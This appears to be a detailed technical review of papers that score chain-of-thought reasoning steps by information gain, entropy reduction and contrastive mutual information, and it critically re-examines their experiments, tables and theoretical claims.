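| Method | Accuracy | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.06 |
| Outcome reward model | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.54 |
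| Math-Shepherd | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Math-Shepherd flagged every step, so its accuracy of 0.60 only means that 60% of the steps in the test were wrong.

The result is a convincing demonstration, but Ton and colleagues designed the third model to expose this weakness. The outcome reward model's predictions are correct, because those chains are certain to fail after step 2. Math-Shepherd's failure also depends on which model writes the rollouts. Ton and colleagues ruled out a more capable model to keep the comparison fair, but such a model could have carried out step 3 correctly from the state after step 2, and its success rate would probably have fallen only after the error.

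### Why the averages can fall below zero

In the toy experiment, the average gain turned negative at the faulty step, although the theorem predicts zero and the identity rules out negative averages. This may be because the experiment averaged only over chains with wrong final answers, while the identity applies to the average over all chains.

This selection alone can produce negative values, even with a perfect supervisor. In an invented example, a question has four equally likely answers, and a step points to the correct one half the time and otherwise to one of the other three at random. After reading the step, a perfect supervisor gives the indicated answer a probability of 1/2 and each of the others 1/6. If the step is right, the probability of the correct answer rises from 1/4 to 1/2, a gain of 1 bit. If the step is wrong, that probability falls to 1/6, a loss of about 0.58 bits. The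 average over all chains is +0.21 bits, as the identity requires, but the average over the wrong ones is −0.58 bits.

Selecting the failures therefore makes errors easier to see and diagnose. Without this selection, the example step has a positive average gain even though it is wrong half the time, so a positive average for a sub-task doesn't mean that the model performs it reliably.

Selection may not fully explain the negative averages. Several of the toy averages are only a few thousandths below zero, and an imperfect supervisor could easily produce deviations that small.

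### Arithmetic with Llama-3-8B

The second experiment uses a real language model, Llama-3-8B, on the task from the earlier example. Ton and colleagues chose x and y at random from the integers below 100,000 and asked the model for 3x, 2y and 3x + 2y. It got the three steps right 80%, 98% and 42% of the time. Most failures occurred at the final addition, typically when one of the two numbers was large and the other small. The supervisor was another copy of Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned for that role. Math-Shepherd used ten rollouts at each cut.

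| Average score | After 3x | After 2y | After 3x + 2y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.027 |
| Outcome reward model | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Math-Shepherd | 0.068 | 0.059 | 0.00069 |

Assuming the usual natural logarithms, a gain of 0.67 nearly doubles the typical probability of each answer token, while 0.027 raises it by less than 3%. The outcome reward model's estimate didn't change, probably because x and y alone were enough to predict failure. Math-Shepherd's share of correct rollouts was already very low after the first step. The share after the last step suggests that the averages come from chains that ended in a wrong answer, because Llama-3-8B got the final sum right 42% of the time overall.

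The low gain at the final addition fits the conclusion that the model fails there, but it could have another cause. The supervisor has read 3x and 2y before that step. If it learned to add them during fine-tuning, it could predict the answer before reading the sum, so even a correct sum would have low gain. Comparing the gain at step 3 for correct and incorrect sums would distinguish between these explanations, but the averages combine both kinds of sums.

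The other two gains also show that the score doesn't measure accuracy. The model doubled y correctly 98% of the time and tripled x correctly 80% of the time, yet tripling x had almost three times the gain. Perhaps this is because 3x is usually the larger part of the sum and so reveals more of its leading digits.

Information gain classified individual steps with an accuracy of 0.76. It flagged only 2% of the correct steps as wrong, but it found only 51% of the wrong ones. Math-Shepherd found 99% of the wrong steps by flagging most steps, including 86% of the correct ones. Ton and colleagues blame high false-positive rates for the weaker results of both baselines. This explanation fits Math-Shepherd but not the outcome reward model, which flagged only 7% of the correct steps.

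### Word problems with deliberately wrong multiplication

For the third experiment, Ton and colleagues had GPT-4 solve GSM8K word problems, label each step by its arithmetic operation, and rewrite the chains so that every multiplication was wrong. They then kept only wrong-answer chains that contained both multiplication and subtraction, and correct-answer chains that contained neither. Subtraction therefore always accompanied failure without causing it. They left out Math-Shepherd, which cannot succeed under these conditions.

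| Average score | Addition | Multiplication (always wrong) | Division | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 0.99 | 0.026 | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| Outcome reward model | 0.46 | 0.024 | 0.38 | 0.013 |

Information gain flagged only multiplication, while the outcome reward model scored subtraction lower than multiplication. A developer who relied on the outcome reward model might wrongly conclude that the language model needed more training on subtraction.

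The score was much worse at classifying individual multiplications and subtractions. It flagged 95% of the wrong steps but also 62% of the correct ones, for an accuracy of 0.72. The outcome reward model flagged every step, for an accuracy of 0.58. Averages over many chains can differ clearly between two operations even if the scores of individual steps overlap heavily.

Some of these false positives may be reasonable. In one of the paper's examples, Julie read 12 pages of a 120-page book yesterday and twice as many today. The altered chain multiplies 12 by 2 to get 46, adds the 12 pages from yesterday to get 58, and subtracts 58 from 120 to get 62. The subtraction is correct, but the number of pages left is 84, so 62 is little help in finding the answer. Information gain measures whether a step helps, and a correct step can still be useless because of an earlier mistake.

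The average gain of 1.06 for subtraction is also hard to reconcile with the theorem. By construction, every chain with a subtraction also has a wrong multiplication, and the multiplication comes first in all three chains that Ton and colleagues print. If multiplication is unidentifiable, a later subtraction should add no information. Another of those chains shows why it can. The problem is to find how many people came if two fifths of 40 two-person chairs are empty. The chain begins by multiplying 40 by 2 to get 134, but then correctly calculates that 16 chairs are empty and 24 are occupied. The correct answer, 48, can be reached from 24, which doesn't depend on the earlier mistake. Real solutions often have separate parts like this, so an error in one part need not stop progress in another.

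### Human labels on competition mathematics

The last experiment is the most realistic because nobody planted the errors. It uses PRM800K, an OpenAI dataset of solutions that fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 wrote to difficult mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. People labeled each step positive if it was correct and reasonable, negative if it was wrong or unreasonable, and neutral if it was ambiguous, for example technically valid but unhelpful. The supervisor was again GPT-2.

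| Average score | Positive steps | Neutral steps | Negative steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 0.168 | −0.011 | 0.058 |
| Outcome reward model | 0.744 | 0.745 | 0.734 |

Positive steps had about three times the information gain of negative ones, while the outcome reward model gave positive, neutral and negative steps nearly the same score. But neutral steps had lower information gain than negative ones, so a low score doesn't identify an error. A harmless step that makes no progress can score lower than a mistake. Ton and colleagues explain that neutral steps add nothing useful. This is sensible, but it implies that the score measures usefulness rather than correctness.

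Negative steps also had a positive average gain, although a wrong step would not be expected to make the correct answer more likely. This may be because a step with a mistake can still use the right method or state most of a result correctly. GPT-2 is also too weak to follow much competition mathematics, so it may respond to superficial clues, such as the numbers in a step.

For the test on individual steps, Ton and colleagues removed the neutral ones and used equal numbers of positive and negative steps.

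| Method | Accuracy | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.37 |
| Outcome reward model | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.18 |

Information gain found many more of the errors than the outcome reward model did, but it also flagged twice as many correct steps. Ton and colleagues write in the abstract of the version published at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning that their method "significantly outperforms existing outcome-based methods". On PRM800K, which method is more accurate depends on how common errors are. If only 100 of 1,000 steps were wrong, information gain would, at the same rates, flag 84 wrong steps and 333 correct ones, for an accuracy of 65%. The outcome reward model would flag 55 wrong and 162 correct, for an accuracy of 79%. The two methods would be equally accurate if about 40% of the steps were wrong. A different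 threshold would change these figures, so the table doesn't show which method is better in general.

Removing the neutral steps also made the task easier for information gain. A threshold high enough to flag many negative steps would probably flag most neutral ones too. Someone looking for errors in real chains could not remove the neutral steps beforehand.

### Models that backtrack

Reasoning models often try an approach, abandon it and return to an earlier point. Ton and colleagues argue that this is compatible with the theorem that nothing after the first failure helps, because the theorem applies only to steps that are necessary for the solution and that the model cannot perform at all. A model that abandons a bad approach and corrects itself evidently has the abilities it needs. Ton and colleagues expect the exploratory step to have a gain of zero or below, and the steps after the return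 to have positive gains.

This is a reasonable prediction, and the correction in the pen problem fits it. But it means that a single low score isn't enough to tell a missing ability from a temporary detour. Someone would have to check whether the gains resume later, and the chair problem shows that they can resume even if the model never corrects its error.

Ton and colleagues cite the PRM800K results as support for this prediction, but those results show only that positive steps have a higher average information gain than negative and neutral ones. The experiment did not analyze chains with backtracking separately or measure the gain at the point where a model corrects itself, so the prediction is still largely untested.

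### The cost of a supervisor

Ton and colleagues say a limitation of their method is that training the supervisor takes a lot of computation. In the toy experiment, they trained a new supervisor for each simulated model. A supervisor learns from one model's chains, so a developer who changes the model may have to train another. Reading the probabilities from an existing model would avoid this training.

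They also acknowledge that someone has to sort the steps by sub-task before averaging. This is easy if every problem has the same three calculations, but for GSM8K, GPT-4 had to label the operations. They suggest using moves such as "stack" and "unstack" as the sub-tasks for block-stacking puzzles, and causal, temporal and spatial reasoning for commonsense questions, but leave both for future work. The sorting matters because the method worked best with averages, yet most chains of thought don't come with a ready list of sub-tasks.

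Scores for individual steps can also serve as training data. *Process Supervision for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Monte Carlo Net Information Gain* (2026) uses information gain to automatically label steps for process reward models, which are trained to score each step of a chain. Human labels are too expensive to collect at scale, and the paper notes that most earlier work covers only mathematics. The PRM800K results suggest that simply applying a threshold to the supervisor's gain would be a risky way to make such labels, because a process reward model trained on them could learn to penalize harmless steps more than mistakes.

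## Can step scores be read from a model's probabilities without training a scorer?

An existing language model can serve as the scorer without further training. The input is the question, the steps up to some point, a prompt such as "The correct answer is:", and then the target answer. One run of the model over this text, known as a forward pass, gives a probability for every token. If 28.80, the answer to the pen problem, takes three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.6, its probability is their product, 0.27. The model is then run again with the next step added to the input. That step's information gain is the answer's new log-probability minus the previous one.

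This only works if the token probabilities are available. *Think or Not?* notes that closed models such as OpenAI's o1 don't expose them, so anyone studying those models has to estimate the answer probabilities by sampling many replies.

### The cost compared with rollouts

The usual automatic way to label steps is to sample rollouts, as Math-Shepherd does. *Process Supervision for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Monte Carlo Net Information Gain* compares the two approaches by the number of tokens the model has to process. For a question of Q tokens, N steps of L tokens each, and S candidate answers of T tokens each, reading the probabilities takes

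Q + N·L + (N + 1)·S·T

tokens. The model can store its intermediate results for text it has already read, so after each step it processes only the candidate answers again. Sampling M rollouts after every step takes

M·L·N(N − 1)/2

tokens, because each rollout has to write all the steps that remain.

Suppose a 100-token question has a chain of ten 50-token steps and a 10-token answer. Reading the answer's probability at every point takes 710 tokens, while eight rollouts per step take 18,000. With twenty steps, the figures are 1,310 and 76,000. OmegaPRM, a method that uses binary search to find the first wrong step, needs rollouts from only a few prefixes but would still take about 6,600 tokens for the ten-step chain. The model also must generate rollouts one token at a time, whereas it can read existing text in parallel.

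Rollouts take a lot of compute, and their results are noisy. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines the quality of a prefix as the probability that the final answer will be correct, which a limited number of rollouts can only estimate. With eight rollouts and a true probability of one half, the standard error is about 18 percentage points. Reading a probability from the model involves no sampling, but it measures how likely the answer is if the model stops reasoning now, not if it continues from the prefix.

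The saving also shrinks when there are many long candidate answers. Thirty answers of 100 tokens each would add 33,000 tokens to the ten-step example, more than the rollouts use. The formula leaves out the tokens needed to sample these answers, each of which comes at the end of a full chain.

### Stopping when the model is certain

*Think or Not?* mainly uses the model's probabilities to calculate entropy reduction, the entropy over the candidate answers before a step minus the entropy after it. Unlike the paper's targeted gain, this doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so a system can calculate it while answering a new question.

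For multiple-choice questions, the researchers closed the thinking section after a paragraph, asked for the answer in a box, and read the next-token probability of each option. For free-form answers, they searched for likely answers by extending the text from the open box, token by token, along several branches until each branch closed the box. They then kept the five most probable answers.

The experiments used two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and three models without a thinking section. The tasks were school and competition mathematics (GSM8K and AIME 2025), academic questions (MMLU-Pro), long stories (MuSR), logic puzzles (ProntoQA) and everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA).

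In chains where QwQ-32B reached the correct answer, entropy fell and the probability of the correct option rose as the model reasoned. These chains already had lower entropy before the first step. On CommonsenseQA, most of the fall came early, while on ProntoQA entropy rose and then fell. A model can also become certain of a wrong answer, so falling entropy may not be a sign of correctness.

The gain per step declined along the chain, and the paper interprets this as evidence that long reasoning is inefficient. But some decline is unavoidable. Four answer options have at most 2 bits of entropy, so fifty paragraphs can remove at most 0.04 bits each on average. A long chain with small gains may be wasteful, or it may just spread the same total gain over more steps.

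The paper's stopping rule, Adaptive Think, checks the entropy after each paragraph. It averages −p log₂ p over the candidate answers and ends the reasoning once the average is at most α × 0.53 bits, where 0.53 is the largest value one term can take. With α = 0.1 and four options, the leading option must reach a probability of about 97% before the reasoning stops. Because the rule divides by the number of candidates, the same setting is stricter for two options (almost 99%) and looser for ten (about 94%).

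The table shows the results for QwQ-32B, with α = 0.1 for the four non-mathematical tasks.

| Task | Accuracy, full reasoning | Accuracy, early stopping | Tokens, full reasoning | Tokens, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 97.0% | 97.7% | 1,132 | 380 |
| AIME 2025 | 70.7% | 71.3% | 14,596 | 4,634 |
| MMLU-Pro | 76.3% | 77.1% | 1,339 | 629 |
| MuSR | 47.1% | 47.9% | 1,686 | 1,078 |
| ProntoQA | 99.4% | 100.0% | 1,167 | 883 |
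| CommonsenseQA | 85.3% | 86.7% | 606 | 263 |

The abstract reports a 1.10% improvement in accuracy and a 50.80% reduction in tokens. The accuracy figure is an average of relative changes and comes to about 0.8 percentage points. On AIME 2025, the improvement is one more correct answer out of 150 (30 problems, five attempts each). It's reasonable to conclude only that early stopping didn't hurt QwQ-32B's accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B lost 1.7 points on MMLU-Pro and 0.8 on MuSR. With a much looser threshold, QwQ-32B's accuracy on ProntoQA fell to 71.6%.

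Part of the token saving probably comes from omitting the written solution rather than shortening the reasoning. A model normally writes out a solution after its thinking section, and QwQ-32B still used 758 tokens per GSM8K problem when the researchers made it skip the thinking. Adaptive Think prompts for the answer directly, so it avoids most of this text. The token counts also probably exclude the entropy checks, which require a search after every paragraph when the answer is free-form.

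### Comparing the correct answer with wrong ones

A step can make the correct answer more probable without favoring it over the alternatives. For example, a remark that the answer is in dollars and cents may double the probability of the correct answer, 28.80, and of every plausible wrong price. The step information gain is then 1 bit, although the remark doesn't help the model choose among these prices.

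Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, solve this by subtracting the average gain of several wrong answers. For a question q, a step s, the correct answer A and wrong answers W₁ to W_M, their score is

score = [log p(A | q, s) − log p(A | q)] − (1/M) Σ [log p(Wₘ | q, s) − log p(Wₘ | q)]

The remark about dollars and cents now scores zero. The misleading third step of the pen problem halved the probability of the correct answer, 28.80, from 1/4 to 1/8. If 34.80 were the only wrong answer in the comparison, and the step also raised its probability from 1/8 to 1/2, the step would score −1 − 2 = −3 bits. With one wrong answer, the score is the change in the log odds between right and wrong. Here the odds went from 2 to 1 in favor of the correct answer to 4 to 1 against it.

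Lee and colleagues use four wrong answers. They show the labeling model the correct answer and ask for plausible incorrect ones, preferably numbers that result from mistakes in the solution, or otherwise numbers close to the correct one. If the model keeps producing correct answers, they change a sign or an operator instead. Which wrong answers they use matters because the second part of the score can miss an error that leads to a wrong answer outside the list, but using one, two or four gave similar results.

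They also average the score over four differently worded prompts and divide each answer's log-probability by the number of tokens in the answer. To turn the scores into training labels, they subtract the median, divide by a measure of spread and convert the result to a number between 0 and 1. If they compute the median over the whole dataset, half of all steps get a label below 0.5, regardless of how many steps are wrong.

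The paper doesn't make clear whether the earlier steps stay in the input when a step is scored. The scoring formula contains only the question and the current step, even though the paper has a symbol for all the steps so far and uses it in the formula for rollouts. The four prompts in the appendix have a place for the question but don't show where earlier steps would go. However, the paper describes the score as the change in the answer probabilities from before the step to after it, which suggests that each step is added to the earlier ones. Anyone reusing the method would need to check the released code.

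If the formula is correct as written, the scorer receives each step without the ones before it. The second step of the pen problem, which only repeats that the price before any discount is 36 dollars, would score about as well as the calculation it repeats. A step such as "Adding these gives 58" would lose most of its value because the scorer's input wouldn't include what "these" refers to.

### What the contrastive labels achieved

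Lee and colleagues labeled 80,000 solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems with Qwen3-8B-Base, then used the labels to train a process reward model based on the smaller Qwen3-4B-Base. For comparison, they trained the same model on labels from eight rollouts per step and on labels from PAV, a rollout method that uses more compute and also measures the progress from one step to the next.

The table compares the trained reward models, not the raw scores. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct step scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5. ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the first error in a solution. PRMBench tests nine aspects of step quality, including redundancy and consistency. The last column shows accuracy on 500 MATH problems when the reward model chooses one of eight solutions to each.

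| Labels | Labeling time | Generated tokens | AUC | ProcessBench F1 | PRMBench | MATH accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight rollouts | 100% | 100% | 0.759 | 27.7 | 38.8 | 45.4% |
| PAV | 117% | 238% | 0.757 | 36.6 | 49.6 | 47.2% |
| Contrastive score | 16% | 2% | 0.765 | 34.6 | 58.8 | 48.2% |
| Hybrid | 30% | 18% | 0.766 | 36.8 | 60.7 | 49.4% |

The contrastive score cut labeling time by 84% and generated tokens by 98%. Labeling time is the better measure of the computation saved, because the model still has to process five answers under four prompts for each step, and the count of generated tokens leaves that out.

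The quality results are less clear-cut. An AUC of 0.765 is hardly different from 0.759. On ProcessBench, the advantage of contrastive labels over rollout labels depends on the loss used to train the reward model. With a loss that ranks steps against each other, rollout labels scored higher, at 37.9 versus 35.6. The advantage on PRMBench is more convincing, since it was at least 11 points under all three losses Lee and colleagues tried. All these reward models are still weak at finding errors. Even the hybrid found the first error in only 18% to 37% of faulty solutions, depending on the dataset.

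The hybrid uses rollouts for the first step and the contrastive score for the rest, because the contrastive scores were noisy for the first steps, when the model is still far from an answer. To check that the hybrid's performance didn't come from the rollouts alone, Lee and colleagues replaced the contrastive scores with random numbers, and the AUC fell to 0.379. Using rollouts for the first three steps raised the AUC to 0.804 and MATH accuracy to 56.6%, but labeling then took 56% of the time that rollouts alone did. Rollouts therefore seem to be worth the extra labeling time early in a solution but not later.

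In an experiment that used only the first bracket of the formula, the gain of the correct answer, the AUC was 0.419, not much better than with random labels. Using only the second bracket, which penalizes gains for wrong answers, gave 0.725. Lee and colleagues argue that a reward model trained on the correct answer alone never learns to reject misleading steps. *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (2026) later used the full contrastive score as a baseline, alongside eight-rollout labels.

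### The claim about Jeffreys divergence

Lee and colleagues also give a theoretical justification. They argue that their score approximates the Jeffreys divergence between the answer probabilities after the step, P, and before it, Q. This quantity adds the two Kullback-Leibler divergences, which measure how far one distribution is from another:

J(P, Q) = KL(P‖Q) + KL(Q‖P) = Σ [P(y) − Q(y)] log [P(y)/Q(y)]

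The difference and the logarithm in each term of the sum always have the same sign, so the divergence is never negative. The contrastive score, however, is negative for a misleading step.

The disagreement is easiest to see with only two possible answers, one right and one wrong. Let p be the probability of the correct answer after the step and q its probability before. The formulas then give exactly

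J = (p − q) × score

Jeffreys divergence measures how far the probabilities moved but ignores the direction. If a good step raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.5 to 0.9, the score is 3.17 bits and the divergence is 1.27 bits. If a misleading step lowers it from 0.5 to 0.1, the score is −3.17 bits, but the divergence is still 1.27 bits.

The two quantities match only if p − q is close to 1, so a single step would have to take the correct answer from almost impossible to almost certain. The derivation assumes that the model's answer distribution after the step is concentrated on the correct answer, which is false for a misleading step and for most intermediate steps of a long solution. It also assumes that the wrong answers are independent samples from the model's distribution before the step, but the model is given the correct answer and told to avoid it when generating them.

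The method doesn't need to be justified by Jeffreys divergence, and log odds explain it better. A reward equal to the divergence would be as high when a step misleads the model as when it makes progress, so the score is useful because it differs from the divergence.

### Labels for tasks with more than one correct answer

*Process Supervision for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Monte Carlo Net Information Gain* got much better results from plain information gain than Lee and colleagues did. It measures the gain from the start of the reasoning, so the value after step i covers all the steps so far:

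IG(i) = log p(correct answer | question, steps 1 to i) − log p(correct answer | question)

A step gets a positive label if this value is above a threshold. The researchers chose the threshold for each subject based on how well a chain's step labels together predicted whether its final answer was correct, so they needed no human step labels.

Plain gain still fails when a correct answer can take many forms. In one example, a model has to write a database query that lists the titles of all fiction podcasts. It writes a correct query that differs from the reference query. As the chain approaches the model's version, the probability of the reference query falls, so plain gain scores good steps as mistakes.

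The paper's remedy is to sample many chains, test their answers, and sort these into correct and incorrect. For code, the test is whether the program runs correctly. The net information after a step is

Net(i) = highest log-probability of any correct answer − highest log-probability of any incorrect answer

and the net gain is Net(i) − Net(0). Like the contrastive score, this compares right answers with wrong ones, but it uses the strongest candidate on each side instead of an average. Averaging lowered the accuracy of the chain labels from 84% to 69%, because many irrelevant candidates diluted the evidence from the few that mattered.

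The highest value also depends on how many answers are in the sample. On 100 MATH problems, label accuracy was 77.9% with all 512 sampled chains, 74.2% with 30 answers and 69.8% with five. The paper reports that its method processed 44 times fewer tokens than Math-Shepherd and 7 times fewer than OmegaPRM.

The researchers trained process reward models with 8 billion parameters on almost 1.5 million labeled chains in mathematics, programming, database queries and medicine. They tested the reward models with best-of-K selection, in which a model writes K solutions and the reward model picks one. The averages below cover seven benchmarks.

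| Way of choosing the answer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One solution, no choice | 38.5% |
| Majority vote | 52.2% |
| Reward model with plain-gain labels | 60.3% |
| Outcome reward model | 62.1% |
| Reward model with net-gain labels | 62.3% |

The outcome reward model, which needs no step labels, came within 0.2 points of the best method and was 4 points better on medical questions. So the step labels added almost nothing on average for choosing among finished solutions. They did help on a physics test outside the training data, where the net-gain model scored 14.7% and the outcome model scored 10.4%.

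Step labels are more useful for locating errors. On ProcessBench, the net-gain model had an F1 score of 73.2, compared with 70.1 for plain gain and 41.1 for Math-Shepherd. These scores can't be compared with those of Lee and colleagues, who list a published Math-Shepherd model at 31.5.

Even so, a score of 70.1 is hard to reconcile with their finding that the correct answer's gain is almost useless as a label. Measuring from the start may partly explain the difference. The total gain can stay low for the rest of the chain after an error, which suits ProcessBench because it asks only for the first error. The reward models were also larger and had far more training data. The same basic quantity can produce good or bad labels, depending on how researchers convert it into labels.

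### Random text as the baseline

Subtracting the gains of wrong answers is one way to remove shifts that have nothing to do with a step's content. Another is to change the text in the baseline, as *IG-Search* does with its random documents:

gain = log p(answer | real documents) − average of log p(answer | random documents)

The random documents come from searches for other questions in the same training batch, so they have a similar length and format. With an empty baseline, the added length and changed layout alone could shift the answer's probability. Using more than three sets brought no further improvement. The model only has to read the short correct answer after each set, and this step added about 6.4% to training time.

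For a question about the father of the founder of experimental psychology, the log-probability of the answer, "Maximilian Wundt", was −1.82 with the real documents and −3.54 with random ones. The gain of 1.72 nats per token shows that the search was useful.

The researchers tested the choice of baseline by training a 3-billion-parameter model with each version and measuring its average accuracy on seven question-answering benchmarks.

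| Baseline for the reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random documents | 43.0% |
| Lowest-ranked documents from the same search | 41.4% |
| No documents | 40.3% |
| No information-gain reward at all | 40.3% |

With an empty baseline, the reward was useless. The lowest-ranked documents made a worse baseline than random ones, probably because the low-ranked documents were still partly on topic and made the real documents look less useful. This is good evidence for using random text as the baseline in search. A similar test for reasoning would replace a step with one of equal length from another problem, but the result may not carry over, because a reasoning step is usually much shorter than a set of documents.

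A drawback of random text is that it can distract the model. The model already knew the capital of France, but the real documents still scored +0.13 because the answer was slightly less likely after random ones. For the completion date of the Eiffel Tower, the search found the right page but scored −0.24. The page also mentioned 1887, the year construction began, and the correct year, 1889, became less likely than it was with random documents.

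*IG-Search* sets all gains between −0.5 and 0.5 to zero to avoid rewarding or punishing such cases. It also reduces the remaining negative gains to a tenth of their size. When they were left at full size, the model learned to avoid searching, and average accuracy fell to 39.1%, lower than with no information-gain reward.

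## Does growing certainty mean progress toward the correct answer?

The stopping rule in *Think or Not?* uses entropy because the correct answer isn't available when a system is answering a new question. But falling entropy is a sign of progress only if the model is becoming more certain of the correct answer.

Step 3 of the pen problem, which wrongly applies the discount to only two pens, shows how far the scores can differ. Suppose that before this step the scorer assigns a probability of 1/4 to the correct answer, 28.80, and 1/8 to each of six wrong answers, including 34.80. After the step, it assigns 1/2 to 34.80, 1/8 each to 28.80 and three other wrong answers, and 0 to the remaining two. The model then stops and answers 34.80.

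| Quantity | What it requires | Question it answers | Score of step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain toward the correct answer | The correct answer | Did the step make the correct answer more probable? | −1 bit |
| Gain toward the model's own final answer | A finished chain | Did the step make the answer the model ended with more probable? | +2 bits |
| Entropy reduction | A set of candidate answers | Did the step make the scorer more certain? | +0.75 bits |

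The gain toward the correct answer is useful on benchmarks and in training, where the correct answer is known. Over a whole chain, the gain toward the model's own answer is usually positive even if that answer is wrong, because a model tends to give the answer its reasoning has made probable. Entropy reduction does not show which candidate answer became more probable.

### Entropy can fall while the correct answer loses probability

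Many papers find that falling entropy accompanies correct answers, even though entropy is defined without reference to the correct answer. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* tries to explain why. Its counterexample, which the first section used to explain negative average gains, shows that the link isn't guaranteed.

In that example, the next token moves the correct answer's probability from 0.5 to either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal chance. The entropy starts at ln 2, or 0.693 nats. Afterwards it is

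−0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.325 nats

whichever token the model wrote, because a 90-10 split is equally certain in either direction. So the model always becomes more certain, although the average gain toward the correct answer is the −0.74 bits calculated earlier, or −0.51 nats.

On a single question, the average gain over all of a model's own chains is at most zero whatever the numbers, if the probability of an answer means the share of rollouts that end in it. The probability before a step is then the average of the probabilities after every step the model might write, just as 0.5 is the average of 0.9 and 0.1. A logarithm falls more when the probability drops than it rises when the probability increases by the same amount, so the average log-probability of any fixed answer can't rise (Jensen's inequality). The model's reasoning can still make the correct answer more probable in some chains.

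Forced answers don't have to follow this rule, because a model that must answer at once can do worse than one that keeps reasoning. Their average gain can be positive because it includes the benefit of doing part of the calculation.

### What the assumption requires

The paper's explanation is that the chains models write usually do carry information about the correct answer. The version of April 2026 states this as

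I(A; C₁, …, Cₖ | Q) ≥ εₖ > 0 for every k ≥ 1

Here Q is the question, A is the correct answer, and C₁ to Cₖ are the first k tokens of the model's reasoning. The assumption applies to all the tokens so far taken together, so single tokens can still be uninformative. It also relates the reasoning to the true answers rather than the answers the model believes. If the assumption fails, a model can become certain for reasons unrelated to correctness. The researchers offer this as a description of hallucination.

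Taken literally, the assumption is false for mathematical problems, which make up three of the paper's four test sets. The question already determines the answer, so the assumption's left side is zero for every k, as in Ton and colleagues' theorem. The assumption makes more sense as a claim about V-information, but the paper's proofs are about Shannon information.

### What a model can learn by imitation

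The researchers trace the property back to human writing. People have limited memory and attention, and language that suits these limits tends to spread information over many small pieces. A solution written by a person should therefore narrow down the answer gradually, even if the writer didn't intend it to, and a model that imitates such solutions should do the same.

The paper's transfer theorem makes part of this argument precise. Training a model to predict human text minimizes the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the text's distribution and the model's. A small change to a distribution over finitely many outcomes changes its entropy only slightly, and mutual information is a difference between entropies. So if human prefixes carry at least ε nats of information about the answer, and the divergence is small enough, the model's prefixes carry at least ε/2 nats.

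The required closeness depends on the number of possible texts. For texts of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, the bound in the proof requires a total divergence below about 15 billionths of a nat to keep even one of the entropies within 0.1 nats. A real language model is very unlikely to come close to this. A better proof might allow a larger divergence, but the current theorem only shows that the information is preserved when the imitation is nearly perfect.

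The theorem doesn't guarantee correctness either. Under the model's own distribution, information about A is information about the answer the model will give. In the counterexample, the token carries 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats of this information, even though it is equally likely to lead toward or away from the correct answer. The researchers acknowledge this gap and call the property that transfers "internal".

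The argument linking growing certainty to the correct answer is informal and based on how models are trained. Pretraining text contains all kinds of writing, so a model can learn to produce reasoning that sounds coherent without becoming more likely to reach the truth. Supervised fine-tuning uses questions with worked solutions and correct answers, so the model learns to write steps that lead to those answers. Reinforcement learning then makes chains with correct answers more common. This argument is plausible, and if it is right, certainty and correctness should go together more closely after fine-tuning.

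### The test on sixteen models

The researchers tested this prediction on sixteen models and four datasets: GSM8K, SVAMP (simple arithmetic word problems), ARC and MATH. They had each model write a chain, then sampled 16 rollouts from regularly spaced points along it, with a limit of 600 tokens. They used the answers to estimate the entropy and the correct answer's probability.

For each chain, they calculated the correlation between the entropy and the surprisal of the correct answer. The correlation is positive if the correct answer tends to become more probable as the model becomes more certain, and negative if the answer tends to become less probable. The table shows average correlations on GSM8K for base models, which have only had pretraining, and for versions with further training to follow instructions.

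| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | −0.530 | 0.522 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | −0.361 | 0.576 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | −0.315 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.682 | 0.744 |

With instruction tuning, the results for the Gemma and LLaMA models changed from clearly negative to clearly positive. Two Qwen base models already had strongly positive results, so a positive result doesn't require instruction tuning. The researchers suspect that Qwen's pretraining text contained more reasoning.

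Developers change many things between a base model and its tuned version, so the researchers also fine-tuned the Gemma-2-2B base model themselves on GSM8K solutions. The correlation started below zero, rose steadily above zero and stayed positive. They then shuffled the tokens of each prefix before measuring the answers. For instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, shuffling lowered the correlation from 0.744 to −0.005, so prefix length alone doesn't explain the result.

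The evidence that reinforcement learning aligns certainty with correctness is weaker. The April 2026 version reports that it brings models close to perfect alignment, but correlations fell in the most direct comparison. Olmo-3-7B-Think's correlation on GSM8K dropped from 0.964 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.885 after additional reinforcement learning, and its correlations on SVAMP and ARC also fell.

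A distilled DeepSeek-R1 model, which was trained on a larger reasoning model's chains, had a correlation of 0.795 on GSM8K but −0.775 on MATH. The 600-token limit may partly explain the negative value, because this model writes long chains and a rollout that hits the limit has no answer. If the estimate counts "no answer" as an outcome, the entropy could be low at the start of a hard problem because nearly all rollouts would hit the limit. At later steps, more rollouts would finish, so the entropy would rise while the correct answer became more probable. The correlation would then be negative even though the model was making progress.

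### Why the correlation is not a test of the assumption

The researchers say they don't verify the assumption directly. It is about mutual information over a population of questions, while each correlation describes one chain. A correlation also ignores the size of a change, so a chain that raises the probability of the correct answer from 1% to 2% can score as high as one that raises it from 1% to 99%.

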